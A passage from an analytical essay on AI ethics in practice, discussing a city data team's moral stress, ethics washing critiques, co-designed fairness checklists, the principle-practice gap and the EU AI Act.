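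But the team had no mandate to decide whether the city may issue fines on the basis of the model. Nor could it provide more bicycle parking. If it ticked a box saying that it had considered misuse, the enforcement department would still be free to ask for the data next year. Another of the city's values made things harder, because the team wanted to be transparent about its models and perhaps share them, which would make them available for uses it disliked. (It was slow to publish code for a less principled reason as well. The ethics owner told Rattay that "you feel kind of naked publishing your code".)

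Rattay and colleagues report that the team made an extra effort to get the potential for misuse recognised, but they do not say what this involved or whether anyone ever proposed using the model for fines.

With the route planner, the ethics owner similarly feared that an app for getting around obstacles would relieve other departments of the pressure to remove them. The team could not rebuild the streets, but it could take other sensible steps. It planned to share its data on obstacles with officials and argue for better infrastructure. The team lead also wanted to tell the public clearly that the pilot would not help everybody.

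According to the paper, people can reduce moral stress by concentrating on small improvements they can make, but ethics workshops encourage them to look at the whole problem, which can make a small improvement feel like failure.

### Ethics as relational practice

Rattay and colleagues describe ethics as a relational practice, in which responsibility is shared between technical experts and the organisations they work in. On this view, making the data scientist more sensitive to ethical issues is not enough to resolve the pavement case, because that also depends on what managers, politicians and other departments do.

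In her thesis, Rattay develops this into an account of situated ethics with four features. Ethics is relational because people work out together what to do, contextual because circumstances limit which decisions they can make, and particular because a general value takes a different form in each case. It is also ongoing, as Shklovski had already argued.

The thesis gives a practical reason why ongoing work fits badly into project management. Toolkits tend to assume that a team can consider ethics at the start of a project, but Rattay never saw a clean start. Usually another department had already identified a problem and imagined a solution, and one team member had then talked to that department and perhaps sketched some code. By the time everyone met for the workshop, other people had made several of the important decisions.

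It was also hard to tell when the work was finished, because every task on the backlog needs a point at which it counts as done and an ethical dilemma has no natural limit. The team had to choose a point that was "good enough", and its members felt guilty about what they left out. This bothered them more than departing from other working procedures did, because falling short on ethics seemed to reflect on them as people.

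Rattay suggests paying attention to the shared visions of the future that influence what people build, the conflicts between values, and the feelings of those who have to deal with those conflicts. She does not propose another toolkit, and she acknowledges that the thesis covers only Europe, does not account for growing regulation and offers no normative guidance. The lack of normative guidance is a serious limit for practitioners, because a team choosing between better information for wheelchair users and less surveillance of everyone else would learn what to look at but still wouldn't know how to choose.

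### What kind of best case?

Rattay and colleagues say the city's effort "can be considered a success" and call it a best-case scenario. The city had spent years on it, the toolkit suited the teams' routines, and this team's members cared about ethics and treated each other kindly. They argue that if even this team struggled, good tools and good intentions are not enough.

That argument is persuasive about the tools, but it is less clear that this was the best case for moral stress. People have to care about their obligations before they can worry about failing to meet them, and the second team, which had worse relationships and less interest in ethics, seemed untroubled by the subject. Moral stress may be strongest in a committed team, or at least easiest to see there. The researchers think they could identify it so clearly because this team felt safe enough to talk about it.

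The success was also partial. It meant that the team adopted the methods, kept using them and pushed for changes. The researchers deliberately did not evaluate the toolkit, and they studied the emotions around the work more than its results, so we cannot tell from the study whether residents got better or fairer services.

The study also cannot show that the toolkit caused the stress, because it covered a single site and had no comparison group. Demand for AI was rising across the city at the same time, and the team had known the manifesto for about six months when Rattay arrived, so there was no record of how its members felt before. A similar team without a toolkit might have worried about the pavement model too. The researchers recognised signs of stress while analysing their notes and interviews, rather than measuring it with a questionnaire. Participants commented on early drafts, which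 helped with accuracy, but some inconsistencies remain. For example, the 2025 paper attributes a remark about a realisation "hitting me in the face" first to the ethics owner and later to the AI specialist. This hardly affects the argument, although attribution matters in a study of who carries the burden.

The paper's broader claims go further than this evidence. It calls moral stress "unavoidable" and suggests that this stress can explain why so many ethics efforts fall short, but the team it describes did not give up. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes a similar "ethical fatigue" among people working on AI elsewhere, with extra strain on women and members of racial minorities whom colleagues expect to speak for inclusion. The city is therefore unlikely to be an isolated case, though this doesn't show that every team will have the same experience.

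### Emotional support and the power to decide

Rattay and colleagues address their recommendations mainly to organisations. Because toolkits leave ethics to small technical teams near the bottom of the hierarchy, the researchers want the people at the top to take responsibility for the emotional strain. They say organisations should expect projects to become more complicated once people raise ethical concerns. Organisations should also hold debriefing sessions where staff can talk about how the work feels, and allow people to admit that they feel inadequate. Teams need to hear that discomfort is a normal part of the work. The researchers report that the city responded enthusiastically to the findings.

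The authors' last piece of advice, to see moral stress as a sign of growth rather than failure, would probably have reassured this team. But discomfort sometimes means something is wrong. The team lead felt that they ran workshops too late, and she was right to want to change that. A manager could also use this advice to dismiss engineers' objections to a pointless chatbot, by telling them their unease is a sign of growth.

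Health care has much more experience with such remedies, and its evidence is not very encouraging. Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, reviewed 32 studies and sorted them by when the intervention acts. Most interventions supported staff around the time of a difficult event, for example through education or ethics consultation, and seven addressed distress afterwards. Only one tried to remove the cause, and only five worked at the level of the organisation. Earlier reviews had found no single intervention that clearly works. Lang-Illievich and colleagues stress that the neglected approaches are untested rather than shown to fail.

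The city's workshops helped people while they faced a dilemma, and debriefing would help them afterwards. Addressing the cause of the stress would mean giving a named person the job of deciding what the chatbot is for, or whether anyone may use pavement data to issue fines. Rattay and colleagues call for wider organisational change and warn against raising moral awareness "without political reach", but they do not specify who should have the power to make such decisions or how a team could get one made.

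## Ethics washing, and whether better checklists or binding rules answer the critique

The city team took ethics seriously and still struggled, but many critics of the technology industry suspect that companies often don't take it seriously. They call it ethics washing when an organization uses the language or procedures of ethics to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing what it does. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, compares this to greenwashing, in which a company pretends to care about the environment, and sees it in business, politics and universities.

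### The charge and the evidence for it

Many technology firms publish ethics guidelines to "wash away" concerns about their policies, according to van Maanen (2022) in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, and some academics would therefore replace ethics with other tools. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* supports this scepticism on the grounds that ethics in the industry is vague and toothless, gives way to corporate incentives, and concentrates on individual engineers while neglecting how companies produce technology. Shklovski shares the last of these complaints.

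Some of the evidence is older than the current interest in AI. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) describes a study of the 1994 Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. Most had adopted ethics codes and policies, which cost little, but they varied widely in how far they put them into practice. Ruster also cites a 2024 study which found that large global firms still rarely implement responsible AI extensively. Such studies can show that companies do less than they promise, but they can't easily show why, because a company that wrote its code to impress regulators would look much the same in these figures as one that intended to follow its code and then cut the budget.

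Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues warn in *When There's no Fun in Funding* that ethicists who work with governments and firms may not be able to tell when their involvement is superficial or manipulative. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade suggest looking at power instead, and argue that an ethics office with power in its organisation is not merely symbolic. Power is easier to investigate than sincerity, because one can ask whether the office has ever delayed a product without knowing what the chief executive privately thinks of the office.

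Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks its critics have started making another mistake, which she calls "ethics bashing". They treat ethics as a communications strategy, set it against politics and social organising, or dismiss moral philosophy as an ivory-tower pursuit. She defends ethics as a kind of inquiry that lets people question any practice and compare policies, so they can also use it to challenge a company's ethics board.

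Her reply is good, because anyone who objects to a sham ethics board needs some view of what the company ought to be doing. It also resembles Shklovski and Némethy's argument that ethics consists in doubting accepted certainties. But a company can pay for excellent inquiry and ignore the results. Van Maanen suspects that ethicists' focus on principles, dilemmas and theory is partly to blame for ethics washing, and wants to make data ethics more political.

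### Insincere companies and sincere teams

Direct accusations of ethics washing by Shklovski are hard to find, though she may have made some. In the start-up study she co-wrote, a presenter told founders that they could fake their principles, which comes close to recommending ethics washing. In the 2025 city study, she and her co-authors cite a finding by Jessica Morley and colleagues that tools for applying AI ethics tend to be either too flexible, which leaves them open to ethics washing, or too strict to suit the context.

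*The Third Moment of AI Ethics* describes an earlier review in which Morley and colleagues matched the available tools to ethical principles and stages of development. Scoring illustrates the dilemma they identified. If teams score themselves on fairness, as the city's teams did, a careless team can give itself full marks. But if the tool instead sets a fixed score that every system must reach, a conscientious team may find that the score measures nothing important about its own system.

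Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing attribute failures to insincerity, whereas Shklovski explains how sincere people get into trouble. The right response depends on the cause. Journalists and regulators can expose a company that is pretending, but exposure doesn't help a data scientist who is already trying hard and has no authority to stop a project.

Both explanations can be true of the same organisation. A company might run ethics workshops for its engineers, publicise them, and never let the results affect a release date. If the engineers are sincere, their moral stress would be a by-product of their employer's ethics washing. The city study can't rule this out everywhere, because the team it followed belonged to an organisation that had spent years on the subject.

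Brent Mittelstadt's explanation for why principles are weak depends little on anyone's motives. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he argues that AI developers, unlike doctors, have no shared aim comparable to serving the patient, no long-standing professional norms, no proven methods for putting principles into practice, and no legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) place him among the scholars who want stronger institutions instead of reliance on individual commitment.

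Shklovski would agree with much of this. The nodes of certainty that she and her colleagues drew from the hackathon, such as standards and certification, would give engineers some of what doctors have. But while Mittelstadt starts by comparing professions, she starts from what developers do and feel at work, which leads her to expect difficulties that better institutions won't remove. Health care gives her some support, because research on moral distress began there even though it has the codes and the penalties.

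### A fairness checklist designed with practitioners

Better checklists would answer Shklovski's critique if it applied only to bad ones. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful attempt at a better checklist. Three of its four authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the fourth was an intern there.

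Earlier AI checklists were weak because most asked yes-or-no questions and few designers had involved the people who would use them. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found a similar problem in aviation. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant and so missed critical actions.

Madaio and colleagues began with 14 interviews about how practitioners dealt with fairness and what they wanted from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at their institution drafted a checklist. The team took the draft to 27 workshops, where 38 participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to change and coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or difficult. In all, the study included 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies.

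The resulting checklist follows a system through six stages, from the first idea to changes after launch. It doesn't set a fairness score to reach. A team using it for software that ranks job applicants would first consider which groups the software might harm and how. It would then define what counts as fair treatment of, say, older applicants, ask people from the affected groups for their concerns, test the software against that definition, and keep checking after release. A team can't complete these items honestly without some argument, and the researchers intended this. They took structural engineering as a model, where checklists are meant to ensure that people have met and discussed the risks, although they acknowledge that little research has examined how well those checklists work.

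In interviews and workshops, practitioners explained why they wanted a checklist. Work on fairness mostly depended on individuals who cared about it, and they suffered socially for it. One said that without a set point for speaking up, the only way to do it was by being "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another explained that when time is short, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Many were anxious about missing something and hoped a checklist would help.

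A checklist can create room for doubt, because a person who raises a concern under an official item is doing their job. There are precedents in accessibility and surgery. A participant recalled that accessibility problems at first wouldn't delay a release, but "now they definitely block shipping". Earlier research on surgery, cited by Madaio and colleagues, found that checklists made nurses feel more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons more likely to listen.

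Other participants had worries much like Shklovski's. One expected "highly procedural processes" to produce a procedural understanding of fairness, and pointed out that product managers are rewarded for looking as if they have done the right thing. If so, ordinary incentives can produce ethics washing without anyone planning to deceive. Many participants thought a checklist would work only if leaders made fairness a priority.

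The 2020 study recorded what people expected of the checklist, before the researchers had tried it with teams. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is based on individual interviews with 13 practitioners from seven organisations about adapting the checklist to their own work. The researchers didn't observe teams. Only three of the 13 had used this checklist before, so most of the others described how they would adapt it, drawing storyboards and thinking aloud.

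Adapting the checklist took considerable work. One participant loved the question of whom a system gives power to or takes power from, but expected colleagues to respond, "What's something actionable?" Somebody would have to turn the question into tasks, as the ethics owner in the city did with her team's sticky notes. Participants mostly expected a project or product manager to lead the adaptation, but were much less sure who would judge whether the team had completed an item properly.

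Participants were also unsure who could stop a release. The checklist tells a team to consider withdrawing or shutting down a system that fails its own fairness criteria and can't be fixed, but one participant asked who would have the authority to make the final "Go" or "No-go" decision. The same accountability gap appears in this checklist even though practitioners helped design it.

The work of adaptation also had benefits. A participant who advised client companies thought the main result of a checklist was the awareness people gained from going through it. Another said an early discussion saved time later, because when someone asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point to its earlier decision that it needed this information to measure unequal effects. These reports come from people who volunteered to talk about fairness, and neither study measured whether any product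 became fairer.

On one point, the second study is closer to Shklovski's position than the first. In 2020, practitioners insisted that a checklist must fit the way their teams already worked. In 2024, Madaio and colleagues noted that project software tends to treat a task as something a team completes once, whereas work on fairness needs revisiting. They ask whether such tools should disrupt existing ways of working instead of fitting into them. Rattay found much the same difficulty in the city team's backlog.

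The checklist is therefore good at helping people notice problems and giving them a legitimate occasion to discuss them, but it does less to establish who has the power to act. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* analysed 27 toolkits and found that they generally share this weakness. Ruster, citing work that includes Tomasz Hollanek's 2024 critique of design toolkits, connects the reliance on technical fixes and toolkits with the technology industry's wider habit of looking for technical solutions. One of the 13 practitioners said the checklist "is designed for people who are engaging in good faith".

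### Is there a gap at all?

People acting in good faith can still disagree about what to do, and some researchers think that talk of a "gap" between principles and practice hides this. Ruster and Davis (2025) argue in *The Gaps that Never Were* that the metaphor encourages people to build bridges, and that the field has responded with many toolkits and frameworks while the problem persists. The metaphor implies that principles and practices are separate and fixed, and that work proceeds in a line from one to the other. In fieldwork with three start-ups that were revising their principles and practices, Ruster and Davis found that the two were mixed together and that values changed over time.

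Do-Ngoc and Carmel develop the objection through 14 interviews with people who build, study or govern AI systems against human trafficking. They chose this field because most people in it are committed to a social purpose, so commercial pressure is a less obvious explanation when they fall short. The interviewees had very different ideas of responsible behaviour. One organisation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the shoulder of anyone using its support chatbot, so it added a quick-exit button, required no user accounts and reset sessions after two hours of inactivity. A developer of investigative tools thought that stopping exploitation mattered more than privacy and was ready to use any relevant data "regardless of any repercussions".

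Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish four points at which an ethical concern can get lost. People may not notice it. They may notice it and decide something else matters more. They may want to act but lack the means, or pass the responsibility to someone else. Or the response they build into the system may later prove too narrow or go unmaintained.

Shklovski's three gaps cover most of this, but not the case where someone sees the issue, can deal with it, and reaches a judgement that others reject. The investigative developer had none of these gaps. Better guidance on implementing privacy would not have changed their mind, because they had already decided how much privacy was worth.

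Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not cite Shklovski, and Ruster and Davis name no individual researchers in their abstract. Their objection applies to her vocabulary more than to her view. She thinks ethics is never finished, so she is unlikely to believe that principles stay fixed while practice catches up with them. Her position also belongs to a broader movement. Öz, Dindler and Lindberg (2025) reviewed research on design ethics in *The Turn to Practice in Design Ethics* and found a shift from fixed, abstract frameworks towards ethics as something that develops within everyday work.

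The word "gap" is still worth keeping because, if principles simply change along with practice, it is hard to say that a company has broken its own. *The Narrowing of Values*, a University of Helsinki post about research on this problem, accepts that people always narrow a principle when they act on it. It suggests asking how reversible the narrowing is and how well it responds to complaints from outsiders. By this test, the investigative developer's view of privacy would be more worrying if the people in the data had no way to challenge it.

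### What binding rules can settle

Law can settle some disagreements that engineers can't, and it applies to companies that are only pretending to care. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, write that self-regulation by AI developers has proved ineffective so far, but warn that overly restrictive rules could harm the economy. The European Union's AI Act, approved in June 2024, turns much of what the hackathon engineers wanted into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties include technical documentation, testing, human oversight and monitoring after release, with fines for breaches. They take effect in stages, and some are not yet in force. They should make it harder for a company in a hurry to drop a check, but they would not have settled the city team's doubts about projects that were legal and still seemed wrong.

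People also have to interpret the rules. The investigative developer said they cared about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, only as far as protecting the data they held. Shklovski's fellowship project on the AI Act examines this kind of interpretation. In *Meet the project*, published by CAS, the Norwegian research centre that hosted the project, its leader, Kjetil Rommetveit of the University of Bergen, asks whether one can meaningfully assess the "risks to a right" such as privacy. Risk management usually reduces a danger to an acceptable level, whereas a right is supposed to protect people even when others would gain from ignoring it. If a technical standard lets a company record a risk to privacy as acceptable, the company could comply with the law by filling in a form, and engineers would still need somewhere to question the result.
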